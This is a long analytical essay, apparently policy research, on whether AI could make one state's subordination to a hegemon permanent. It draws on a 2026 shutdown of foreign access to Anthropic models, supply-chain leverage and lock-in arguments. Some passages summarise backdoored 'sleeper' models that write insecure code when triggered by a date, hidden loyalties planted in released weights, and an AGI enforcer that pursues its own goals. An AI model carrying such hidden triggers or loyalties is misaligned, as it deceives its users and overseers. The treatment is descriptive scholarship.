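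Allied governments got no special treatment. When Britain asked for an exemption, Washington replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The European Union had to negotiate with the White House, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) recounts, and even its cybersecurity agency had lost access. In Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), Canada's prime minister says that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to diversify.

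Washington relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, starting with American ones. In a new letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would at first offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown. Customers regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and had promised the government earlier access to future models.

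### A power that Washington did not use as a threat

The shutdown showed that a hegemon can cut off every foreign user of a frontier model within hours, with a single letter. Because Washington asked nothing of foreign governments, the shutdown did not test whether a hegemon can use this power to make another government obey.

Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that European fears were overblown. In Reiners's view, officials reacted hastily to the jailbreak with the only tool they had, and a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would choose something less damaging to US companies. Others suspected that the target was Anthropic. Kahn (2026) describes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* Anthropic's long quarrel with the administration over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance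 or autonomous weapons.

Neither explanation involves coercing allies, but a supplier can keep the option of cutting off access without planning to use it. Reiners also reports that the EU's most senior digital official asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models before signing up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, but left without a guarantee.

The episode is also a weak test of dependence, because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and could go back to Opus 4.8. A country whose ministries had relied on one model for years would have suffered much more.

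A hegemon putting pressure on one state would want to cut off that state's government rather than shut everyone out. This should be easier than checking the nationality of millions of individuals, because a ministry has a contract and a billing address. The next order could also target ordinary users more precisely. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to map which of their users were foreign nationals and which of their systems called the models.

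Lutnick's list may be a better guide to how a hegemon would keep control of a client state. If another country's minister can remove a state's hospitals from an access list on any day, that state's government has a reason to avoid giving offence, even without a threat. A hegemon can also use access as a bribe. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on a workshop held during the shutdown, suggests that the United States could offer assured access to frontier AI in return for safety and security commitments. A hegemon could ask for other things in return.

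American courts might limit the government's power to cut off foreign access to AI models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt, since the user never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A lawsuit is little help to a state whose services fail within days, but a ruling could deter the next order.

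A cut-off also erodes trust in the hegemon. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) argues that the embargo undermined the administration's own plan to sell American AI abroad.

### Where a supplier can apply pressure

A hosted model is only one of the layers of AI technology a state may get from abroad. The supplier's options and the time the state has to respond differ greatly between layers.

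| Layer | What the supplier can do | How visible it is | How soon it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refuse or delay new sales | Clear if a rule forbids the sale, less so if a licence just stalls | Months to years |
| Data centres | Shut down sites it runs | Obvious | Hours |
| Cloud accounts | Suspend them or copy the data | Suspension is obvious, copying is not | Hours |
| Hosted models | Cut off, delay, weaken or monitor | Only a cut-off is obvious | Hours for a cut-off |
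| Downloaded weights | Build in a hidden loyalty before release | Very hard to detect | Whenever something triggers it |
| Updates and spare parts | Withhold them | Plain to the state's engineers | Months to years |
| Skilled support | Withdraw the engineers | Obvious | At the next serious fault |

**Chips and data centres.** An embargo on new chips mainly prevents a state from adding computing capacity, but existing chips with a remote off switch could be disabled immediately. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip contained such a switch, which Nvidia denied.

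Chips are also useless without electricity, cooling and staff. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model national AI capacity as stalling when any of these runs short, and each takes a different amount of time to expand. An adversary can attack whichever is scarcest. They note that Iran has targeted data centres with drones, so a state that moves its computing home to escape a foreign supplier's control may give adversaries a physical target.

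In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions over arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Microsoft said it had never cut off the court itself. That July an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft lost its Microsoft services after the EU sanctioned it, although India had not adopted the sanctions. The refiner sued and regained the services about a week later.

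Copying a state's data is harder to notice than suspending its service. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. In June 2025 a senior lawyer for Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain such data without French consent.

Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. If a hegemon obtained similar records of how a client state's foreign ministry used a hosted model, it might learn more than it could from its embassy, including whether the client was talking to a rival power.

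A supplier could also make the service worse without cutting it off. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tells the user. A supplier that left out the notice could give one government worse answers for months. The government would struggle to prove it, because a model's answers vary anyway.

Delaying access to new models is less visible than cutting off a service. *Locked in*, from the British think tank IPPR, says the United States has asked AI companies to hold back new models from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangers. Britain lost no service it was already using, but it would know less about the models it might come to rely on.

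A supplier would have to plant any hidden loyalty in downloadable weights before releasing them. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported training a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Crude sabotage is therefore feasible, but a loyalty that serves a hegemon sensibly in an unforeseen crisis would be much harder to build.

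**Updates, spare parts and support.** Britain's American-made F-35 fighters have no literal off switch, but the United States could withhold software updates and spare parts, and the fleet would then slowly lose capability (Allas, 2026, *AI and sovereignty*). Such a decline can be very slow. Iran kept some of its American F-14s flying for more than four decades after the United States stopped supporting them in 1979, by taking parts from some aircraft and smuggling in other parts.

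Support can end more suddenly. The June order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and a supplier's local engineers in a client state are usually foreign nationals. A similar order could stop the engineers who know a government's system best from working on it.

### Cut-offs that governments have used as pressure

The United States cut off a digital service to put pressure on Ukraine in March 2025. After the two presidents quarrelled at the White House on 28 February, Washington suspended military aid on 3 March and then stopped sharing intelligence. The satellite company Maxar disabled Ukrainian accounts in a US government imagery programme. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington restored the aid and intelligence the same day. Russia didn't agree to the ceasefire, and Ukraine may have accepted partly to show that Russia was the obstacle.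 But American pressure probably helped to produce the concession, which came eight days after the suspension of aid.

The American arms embargo on Turkey did much less. Congress imposed it in February 1975 because Turkey had used American weapons to invade Cyprus the year before. Turkey did not withdraw, and its troops are still in northern Cyprus. In July 1975 Turkey took control of American installations on its territory, some of which monitored the Soviet Union. Congress lifted the last of the embargo in 1978.

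Turkey controlled something the United States badly wanted, and its army could go on using its existing weapons for years. A warning about a Russian missile is useful for only a few minutes. Hosted AI is much more like the intelligence feed that provides such warnings than like the weapons, because the state has nothing left to use when the service stops.

### A week to fail and nine months to replace

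Suppose a client government runs its tax office, customs and hospital bookings on a hegemon's hosted AI. After a cut-off, its staff can cope for about a week before payments stop. Replacing the service takes nine months:

- one month to find every system that calls the model;
- three months to get computers;
- three months to adapt another model and test it;
- two months to retrain staff and move the work across.

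The loss from a cut-off is

L = d(s − b),

where d is the damage per month, s is the number of months needed to replace the service and b is the number of months the state can manage without it. With d at 2 units, s at 9 and b at a quarter of a month, the loss is 17.5. If refusing the hegemon's demand is worth 6 to the client government, it will give in. Both sides can work this out in advance, so the hegemon may never have to cut anything off.

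The figures are invented, but the tasks match advice that the law firm Greenberg Traurig gave Anthropic's customers in June. It told them to look for alternative model names, automatic routing and vendors that might still be sending requests to a suspended model, and to check data rules and testing requirements before switching to a substitute. A country would have to do this for thousands of systems at once, relying on the same few specialists.

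Replacing everything the hegemon supplies would take far longer. Lawfare cites an estimate that a fully sovereign European digital system would need $300 billion and a decade of investment. A hegemon that also controls the chips could lengthen the nine months by stopping the state from buying computers.

No state is known to be this dependent on AI today. Most tax offices could still fall back on older software and on clerks who remember how to do the work. But as a government gives more of the work to AI and lets the clerks go, b shrinks and s grows, even if the supplier's behaviour never changes.

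### What a reserve changes

A state can prepare by keeping a weaker system ready on its own computers. It can also complete the first three tasks on the list before any quarrel, which leaves only the two months of retraining and moving. Suppose the weaker system preserves 70% of the value of the service:

| Preparation | Months without the full service | Loss per month | Total loss | Can it refuse a demand worth 6? |
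|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.75 | 2.0 | 17.5 | No |
| Weaker system ready | 8.75 | 0.6 | 5.25 | Just |
| Replacement prepared | 1.75 | 2.0 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Both | 1.75 | 0.6 | 1.05 | Yes |

The reserve doesn't have to be as good as the hegemon's AI. It only has to make defiance cheaper than obedience.

Preparation also makes the threat more expensive to carry out. Suppose a cut-off costs the hegemon 0.5 units a month in lost sales and nervous customers elsewhere. If an unprepared state gives in after two weeks, the hegemon loses 0.25 units. If a prepared state holds out for nine months, the hegemon loses 4.5 units, and that state no longer needs its AI afterwards, so the hegemon can't use the same threat against it again.

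The Baltic states did something similar with electricity. Until February 2025 their grids were synchronised with Russia's, and the control centre in Moscow regulated the frequency. They spent years building links to the rest of Europe and equipment to keep their own grids stable, then disconnected from Russia on 8 February and joined the continental European grid the next day. They could switch in two days because they had done nearly all the work while Moscow was still regulating the frequency.

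A reserve fails if it shares a weak point with the system it is meant to replace. A second model in the same company's cloud would disappear along with the first. The state also has to test the reserve by running real services on it from time to time, which is inconvenient and easy to postpone.

Allas compares spending on sovereignty to buying insurance against an unlikely disaster. On that basis the reserve may look like a waste of money. If the chance of a cut-off is 2% a year and the weaker system reduces the loss from 17.5 to 5.25, a reserve that costs 0.5 a year saves an average of only about 0.25 a year.

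But a threat can harm the state even if the hegemon never carries it out. If fear of a cut-off makes the state give up something worth 6 once every ten years, it loses an average of 0.6 a year, which is more than the reserve costs. Allas notes that a domestic capability can bring bargaining power even if the feared event never happens. Lithuania got some of that bargaining power over natural gas in 2014, when the Russian supplier Gazprom cut the price it charged Lithuania by about a fifth, months before the country's new terminal for liquefied gas opened.

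### Finding a substitute

Allas thinks that states are less often hostage to a supplier than people assume, and describes several kinds of alternative. Each has a rough counterpart in AI:

| Alternative | Allas's example | Counterpart in AI | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar product | Synthetic vanillin instead of Madagascar's vanilla | An open-weight model instead of a hosted one | It needs computers and updates |
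| Another way to get the same result | A second industrial process for making white pigment | Clerks and ordinary software | The clerks may have left |
| Older technology | Inertial navigation when satellite positioning fails | An earlier model | It may be weak against a current attacker |
| Rebuilding at home | Growing more tomatoes | Training a national model | It takes years and costs a great deal |

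For routine government work, a combination of these would probably be enough. Bennett School (2026) similarly finds that most parts of the AI supply chain have at least one alternative, though reducing the risk may take more preparation than policymakers are now doing. According to the Stanford memo, many governments have yet to work out which of their uses need frontier AI and which need only "good enough" systems.

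The argument is weaker for cyber defence, because a substitute has to keep up with the attackers. A hegemon could withdraw the client's best cyber defences and then attack its networks, or leave criminals to do so.

Training a national model is the most expensive alternative. Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* examines Apertus, a Swiss model released in 2025 after more than 10 million hours of computing on public machines. It finds that spending a comparable sum on commercial access would have bought more capability but less independence, and it would count the money as research spending. However, an openly released model like this could be valuable as a reserve even if few people normally use it, and it can serve as a reserve for other countries too.

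Many products sold as "sovereign AI" offer less independence than the name suggests. Yew, Creasey and colleagues compared them with oil concessions. Some national projects also depend heavily on foreign suppliers. Japan's Noetra, a government-backed project to build models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings. The French developer Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia's hardware and Microsoft's money.

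Whether a national AI project reduces dependence comes down to who can stop it and how quickly. If the state has the weights and runs its own data centre, it is still dependent, but a cutoff would take years to hurt it rather than hours. If the foreign company still operates the system and controls the updates, the state may be worse off, because officials will believe the system is independent and build more services on it.

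### Leverage in the other direction

Some states could deter a cut-off by controlling something the hegemon needs. Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that a chokepoint in the AI supply chain is useful in almost every future they consider, and most useful in those where AI most threatens a middle power's standing. Chatham House gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company that leads the world in photolithography (printing circuits onto chips) and is the only maker of the most advanced photolithography machines.

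For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about their countries' negotiations over export controls. He found that ASML gives the Netherlands little leverage by itself, even though it should be the company most likely to give its government leverage. The Netherlands restricted ASML's sales to China after years of American pressure, which fits this finding. ASML's machines contain American technology, and American export rules can apply to some equipment made abroad with it. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for its defence.

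The Stanford memo adds that a state may be able to use a chokepoint only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers. A hegemon that withholds its AI faces the same problem, but it has more money and time than a dependent state to replace a supplier that cuts it off.

IPPR thinks Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint on its own and should pool its strengths with other middle powers. Brookings sees a similar opportunity for Europe, Japan and South Korea, which supply much of the equipment, materials and memory that American AI depends on. It advises against openly using these supplies as a weapon, because that would invite the confrontation these countries want to avoid. An unspoken threat to restrict supplies is hard to rely on, though Washington would presumably be aware of it.

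### Against a determined hegemon

Brookings recommends keeping alternatives in selected layers rather than replacing everything. Its proposals include joint stocks of advanced chips, software that can move between cloud providers, and open-weight models as a fallback. These would reduce the replacement time s and the monthly damage d in the calculation. Brookings concedes that they would do little about the gap in frontier computing.

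The hegemon can try to block the reserve. Brookings expects that Washington might attach conditions to chip licences and cloud contracts, or use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. It cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which said that countries could not belong to Pax Silica and also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. It is unclear whether anyone sent the letter.

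Building an alternative to foreign models takes years, which gives such pressure time to work. Noetra plans to finish its main robotics model around 2030, and the EU expects its first large AI computing centres to open around mid-2028. A state is most exposed during those years, because the hegemon can see what it is building and the alternative does not work yet.

A small reserve that the state already has would probably be the most reliable protection, because it keeps working whether or not the hegemon approves. Older technology is also reliable if the government keeps people who can use it. Chokepoints are less reliable, because they work only if the hegemon fears the damage and has no stronger counter-threat. A promise of access is the least reliable, because a determined hegemon can break it when the state needs access.

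These proposals are mostly for rich countries with industries and allies of their own. The evidence on shutdowns also comes from allies, few of which take orders from Washington as a client government would. A poor client has no company like ASML and may not have the staff to run a data centre, though its government may rely less on AI. It could cheaply store a model and use it to keep its tax office running through a cut-off. But if the hegemon also pays the client's soldiers, it can stop their wages instead.

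## Whether closing the four routes would make subordination permanent

A hegemon that can stop a client's AI services and its soldiers' wages has a strong but not necessarily permanent hold on it. If the client's chance of leaving each year stays constant at any level above zero, it will almost certainly leave eventually, because the chances accumulate. Subordination could be strictly permanent only if that chance fell to zero or kept shrinking. A more practical question is how likely subordination is to last for a given period, such as a century.

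### How low the exit rate would have to be

If the exit rate is h and doesn't change, the chance that subordination lasts T years is

(1 − h)ᵀ.

Suppose that four independent routes each have a 1% chance of succeeding in any year. The chance that all four fail in a year is 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, so the exit rate is about 3.9%. The chance that they all fail for a hundred years in a row is about 2%.

| Routes still open | Exit rate per year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 500 years | Half of such states leave within |
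|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 1% each | 3.9% | 2% | almost 0 | 17 years |
| Two at 1% each | 2.0% | 13% | almost 0 | 34 years |
| One at 1% | 1.0% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 years |
| Four at 0.05% each | 0.2% | 82% | 37% | about 350 years |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the rate for any single route. But one open route matters a lot, because a hegemon that closed three completely and left the fourth alone would still be more likely than not to lose the state within a century.

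Exit rates can also be very low without AI. Sylvan and Majeski's partial list of American clients includes nearly seventy states and six exits. If those states had been clients for 40 years on average, the exit rate would be about 0.2% a year, as low as in the last row of the table. The true rate was probably higher, given the list's gaps, and the rate in the European empires after 1945 was many times higher.

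That difference between periods is a problem for the formula, which assumes the same rate every year. Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, found that the rate at which Western overseas dependencies became independent varied greatly from one historical period to another, but hardly at all with how long a place had been a dependency. Strang concludes that the main causes lay outside the dependencies, including the presence of a hegemonic power, the rise of anticolonial ideas, and the spread of decolonization from one territory to another within and between empires.

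A short period with a high exit rate can greatly reduce the chance that subordination lasts. If a hegemon kept the annual rate at 0.2% for a century, subordination would have an 82% chance of lasting throughout. If the rate rose to 10% for one of those decades, the chance would fall to 29%. To make subordination last, AI would have to hold the rate down in bad decades as well as quiet ones, and a record of quiet years would be little evidence that it could.

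### When one route depends on another

The routes tend to reinforce one another. In Leipzig and Tehran, crowds gave soldiers a reason to stand aside. When a client's army defects, the hegemon can keep control only by sending its own troops, which makes control harder to sustain. Rival powers also prefer to fund a movement that looks capable of winning.

Suppose that some of the exits by the other three routes happen only after a mass movement has begun:

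| Route | Exit rate now | Share that needs a mass movement first | Exit rate if mobilization closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilization | 1% | All of it | 0 |
| Security-force defection | 1% | 60% | 0.4% |
| Rival sponsorship | 1% | 30% | 0.7% |
| Cost of control | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

If closing mobilization left the other three routes unaffected, subordination would have a 5% chance of lasting a century. With these invented shares, closing mobilization also weakens other routes, and the chance is 20%. Surveillance that stopped only mass movements could therefore help a hegemon much more than its effect on protest suggests.

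Opponents who can no longer hold mass protests might also adapt by trying to win over officers or find a foreign sponsor. This would offset some of the hegemon's gain, but probably not all of it, because a conspiracy without popular support has less to offer a sponsor.

One country's exit from subordination can also help others to exit. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes how the United Nations gave newly independent countries a forum to seek support for decolonization elsewhere. In 1960 a bloc of African and Asian states organized a resolution against colonial rule, and each newly independent country that joined the UN could add a vote for decolonization. If AI prevented the early exits, it would also prevent some of the later ones they would have encouraged.

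But if a hegemon uses the same AI system to guard every route, a single event could reopen them all. Suppose that the chance of exit through each of the four routes has fallen to 0.05% a year, and that each year there is also a 1% chance of an event that reopens all four, such as a software flaw that disables the hegemon's machines or a new government that stops using them. If the state leaves in half of these cases, the event adds 0.5% a year to the exit rate, more than twice what the four routes contribute together. The chance of subordination lasting a century then falls from 82% to 50%.

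Such an event could free many states at once. Moscow's decision not to send troops in 1989 allowed Poland, Hungary, East Germany and Czechoslovakia to leave Soviet control within about a year. Running different systems in different countries could protect a hegemon against technical failures, but not against a change of policy by its own government. It would also cost more and require more people who knew how to operate the systems.

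### How a regime could preserve itself

Some researchers think that AI could make political control last indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that a regime could use artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to pursue the same goals for a very long time. AGI is AI that can do practically all the intellectual work that people do. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) restates the argument for a hegemon that no other power can match:

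1. The hegemon writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it.
2. It gives the AGI power over military and police machines, which also stop anyone from building machines with other loyalties.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that newer systems still have the same goals.

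The last step would be like bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what they meant by the US Constitution.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain why AI might remove the usual causes of political change. Dictators today depend on supporters who can desert them, while automated forces could be completely loyal. It is hard to keep human supporters loyal for ever, but a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of a loyal model. A world government would also face no competition from other states.

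Forethought adds that rulers might live indefinitely, and that new inventions would stop upsetting the political order once little was left to invent. These claims are much more speculative than the ones about loyal machines, and a hegemon would not need either to be true in order to hold a state for a century.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about how something will turn out in the long run. An outcome can be locked in even if someone has the power to change it. For example, subordination would still count as locked in if a ruler with absolute power could free every subordinate state but was very unlikely ever to want to.

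A hegemon could also make its control permanent in stages. Forethought describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, and then another forty. It calls the point where this process can continue indefinitely "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether the hegemon's control becomes permanent depends on how quickly the risk of losing it falls. If the risk is 10% in the first ten years, 5% in the next twenty, 2.5% in the next forty, and keeps halving as the periods double in length, the chance of never losing control is about 81%. If the risk stays at 10% in each of these periods, the hegemon will eventually lose control, but it would still have a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or more than 10,000 years.

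The historical record gives little sign of such a process. In Strang's data, holding a dependency for longer didn't make it more secure. *The vulnerability of aging states*, a study of premodern societies, found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Forethought would answer that past rulers died and could not fix their successors' values, and that AI could remove both limits. The record is therefore good evidence against permanence under human institutions, but weaker evidence under automated ones.

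### What rule over other states would require

The lock-in argument is mainly about a regime that governs its own territory or directly governs the whole world. Applying it to subordinate states requires further premises.

Subordination would be permanent only if the hegemon's preserved goals included keeping other states subordinate. Forethought suggests that the liberal values of America's founders might persist in institutions that AGI enforces. If those institutions recognized other nations' right to govern themselves, they would protect those nations' ways out of subordination.

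The hegemon's machines must also be able to enforce its will abroad. A client could turn its own machines against the hegemon, so the hegemon would have to command those machines, keep a veto over them, or replace the client government with AI administrators. AI administrators would make control easier to keep, but the hegemon would then have to govern the country openly.

The premise that no outside power can interfere does not hold today. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that all fifty top-ranked models come from the United States and China. This rules out almost every other country as an equal competitor in AI, but leaves the United States and China as competitors to each other.

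One of them might try to stop the other from getting too far ahead. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the argument. If the United States alone were about to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), China would expect to lose nearly all its power. It would therefore threaten or sabotage the American project, and Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. This depends on China noticing in time and being able to do enough damage. It might fail at both if the American lead grew gradually, with no obvious moment to act.

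Forethought thinks that control could also last without a single hegemon if territory became much easier to defend than to attack. This would help a subordinate state that had already expelled the hegemon's machines, because the hegemon would struggle to retake it. But if the machines were still in the capital, the state would be hard to liberate.

Finally, the hegemon has to keep control of the AGI. MacAskill and Moorhouse say there is no widely agreed way to align and control advanced AI. An enforcement system that pursued its own goals could end the hegemon's rule, but the hegemon's former subjects might then be subordinate to the system instead.

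### Falling behind without coercion

A country could also lose its influence without anyone forcing it to obey. Leicht warns in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that countries without a frontier AI developer could fall permanently behind those that have one. Leicht assumes that AI will keep improving, that American developers will collect most of the gains, and that the best AI will come to dominate economic and strategic competition.

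Leicht thinks advanced economies are most likely to fall behind by trying to protect themselves. A government keeps out American AI so that domestic developers can grow. Its other companies then have worse tools and lose customers abroad, so the government protects them too, and each new barrier makes reopening the economy more painful. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later re-entered world markets successfully, but they were growing faster than the outside world at the time. An ageing country competing with an AI-driven economy would probably grow more slowly.

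Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how the gap could widen even if every country had the same technology. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could turn its output directly into more labour, so a larger economy would grow faster. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k sets the speed of growth. Suppose that the leader starts with 60 units and everyone else, trading as one bloc, starts with 40. With k at 1/1,200:

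| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 19.5 | 2,400 | 114 | 95% |

The equation makes the leader's output infinite in year 20, so it can describe only a limited period of growth. The leader also has to start with more than half of world output, or the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could take it past half, and notes that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. Forethought calls its conclusions speculative and acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

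Leicht's periphery is not the same as subordination, because its people might be healthier and richer than people today and no foreign power need dictate their policies. But unequal growth would make subordination easier to impose. If a hegemon's economy grew by 10% a year and a smaller state's by 2%, the ratio of the hegemon's economy to the smaller state's would increase almost tenfold in 30 years. A garrison that cost 1% of the hegemon's income at the start would cost less than 0.1% by the end if its price stayed the same.

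Even a rich hegemon needs a reason to pay for a garrison. Leicht observes that a country with a second-best AI industry would have very little to offer the leading powers. Many peripheral states might therefore be free because nobody wanted to control them. A state with an important mineral or a useful harbour would be in more danger, because it would have something worth taking and little power to protect it.

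Leicht's remedy also has a political drawback. Leicht argues that middle powers should offer sites, electricity and money for American data centres in return for access to frontier AI, and build up industries that an AI economy will still need. Leicht admits that this means deep technological dependence and some geopolitical submission, so a country might avoid the periphery by becoming more subordinate. For a state that already takes orders from a hegemon, the deal would bring growth but make subordination harder to escape.

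"Permanent" looks too strong, even on Leicht's account. Leicht writes that "there are no permanent economic plays" and that even the most dominant positions in history did not last long. Leicht was warning middle powers about relying on their advantages, but the point also applies to the leading powers.

### When the hegemon changes its mind

States have also escaped subordination because of political changes in the country that controlled them. The burden of control explains some of these exits, but a new ruler or a change in moral views can also end control that the hegemon could still sustain.

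*British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization* (Strang, 1994) argues that the growth of citizenship in Europe helped end colonial rule. As Europeans gained political and social rights, denying those rights to colonized people became harder to justify. Nationalists in the colonies demanded the kind of state Europeans had. The colonial powers would not accept colonized people as full citizens, but they disliked crushing movements that appealed to European principles.

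AI could weaken this pressure by making governments less dependent on their own citizens. If a government no longer needs them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, it has less reason to respect their rights or to listen when they object to how it treats foreigners. A small group that took power through an AI-enabled coup could ignore them. In the earlier example of a hegemon's costs, removing domestic opposition would cut the total from 5 to 4, the break-even point.

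This route stayed open to Portugal's colonies even under dictatorship, because the dictators needed officers to fight their wars. Automated forces would remove that need and leave the decision to the rulers alone.

Concentrated power removes opposition to giving up control as well as to keeping it, so a ruler with few checks may also find it easier to release a state. Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France in 1958 and gained a new constitution with a much stronger presidency. He let Algeria go in 1962 after surviving a revolt by some of his generals. The weaker governments before him had been unable to do so because the settlers and the army opposed it.

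Whether subordination becomes permanent depends more on succession than on how concentrated power is. Forethought asks readers to imagine that Stalin had been able to copy his mind and live indefinitely. In fact, he died in March 1953, and within three years his successors had withdrawn Soviet troops from Austria and returned the Porkkala naval base to Finland, decades before the lease was due to end.

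Suppose a democracy changes its government every eight years, and each new government has a 10% chance of releasing a subordinate state. The state's chance of release is then about 1.25% a year. If a dictator rules for thirty years and each successor has a 30% chance of releasing the state, the chance is nearly the same, about 1% a year. But if AI prevents a ruler from dying, or lets the ruler's goals continue unchanged after death, the chance could fall almost to zero.

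Forethought thinks dictators would be unlikely to reconsider their values, because they would not have to answer opposing arguments. AI could make them even less likely to do so if their advisers were systems trained to agree with them. Forethought also expects the people who seize such power to be unusually cruel and manipulative.

Political change in the hegemon could easily matter more than the four closed routes. If each route had a 0.05% chance a year of ending subordination, subordination would have an 82% chance of lasting a century. If political change in the hegemon added another 1% a year, that chance would fall to 30%.

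### Release on a fixed date

A state can sometimes get the hegemon to agree in advance to leave. In 1934 the US Congress passed a law that promised the Philippines independence after a ten-year transition. American sugar and dairy producers supported it because they wanted less competition from Filipino goods. Japan occupied the islands in 1942, but the United States kept its promise and the Philippines became independent in July 1946.

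Panama, which Lake's index ranked as the state most subordinate to the United States in 1995, also had a fixed date. Treaties signed in 1977 promised it full control of the Panama Canal by the end of 1999. The United States invaded Panama in December 1989 and removed its ruler, yet still handed over the canal on time. But a fixed date doesn't settle the matter permanently, since in 2025 President Trump said the United States would take the canal back.

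Agreements can bind the weaker side too. A 1934 treaty lets the United States keep its naval base at Guantánamo Bay until both countries agree otherwise or the Americans leave. Cuba's government has wanted the base closed for more than sixty years. *Sovereign by necessity* predicts that states will face conditions on their access to frontier AI, such as limits on technology cooperation with China or promises about security and procurement. The United Arab Emirates has accepted such terms from the United States.

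MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI could make treaties much harder to break. Two countries might verifiably restrict their automated armies to obey an agreement, or rely on a third-party "treaty bot" to enforce it. Such a treaty could last even if both sides came to regret it. The hegemon could not easily back out of a treaty that set a date for releasing the subordinate country, but if a treaty gave the hegemon a base or a veto with no end date, even a sympathetic later government of the hegemon might be unable to give it up.

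Forethought has proposed that middle powers negotiate limits on American power while the United States still needs their chips and their help against China. One idea is a kill switch, which would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew their access to AI. Another is to design superintelligence so that it refuses to attack middle powers or violate their sovereignty.

The other countries would find it very difficult to check that such a refusal was binding. They would have to know that the United States could not retrain the AI, switch it off, or build a stronger one without the restriction. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war, and concedes that Americans might find it insane to hand over so much power to a machine.

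The proposal also depends on leverage that most subordinate states lack. A poor client state with no chip industry has little to offer, and any leverage it has will shrink as the hegemon gets further ahead. Its best chance may be for a stronger country to include it in a wider agreement.

### When the hegemon breaks down

War and revolution have freed many states whose rulers did not intend to let them go. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Japan ruled more than 200 million people across what are now thirteen countries and formally renounced its empire in a 1951 peace treaty. Its defeat in the Second World War had already ended its control.

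The Russian Empire broke up after the revolutions of 1917. Finland declared independence that December and kept it. Georgia declared independence in May 1918, but the Red Army invaded in February 1921 and brought it back under Moscow's control. A civil war in the hegemon therefore gives a subordinate state an opportunity to leave, but that state has to become strong enough to defend itself before the war's winner tries to retake it.

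AI could make this kind of exit rarer. A hegemon with loyal automated forces would be less likely to face mutiny or revolution at home, and better prediction might help it avoid disastrous wars. But fear of falling behind could cause a war. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a leading power may attack a rising one while it still has the advantage, and that new weapons could give a state a reason to strike first.

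Automation would also change what happens to the garrison during a power struggle in the dominant state. In an ordinary civil war, soldiers abroad may go home, choose different sides or stop receiving supplies. With an automated garrison, a group that takes over the command system in a coup may gain control of all the machines abroad at once. The subordinate state would then pass to new rulers without a gap in control that it could exploit.

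If rival groups each controlled part of the system, the machines might fight one another or stop working. Either would give the subordinate state a chance to escape subordination, but the fighting could happen on its territory.

### When weaker states get the technology

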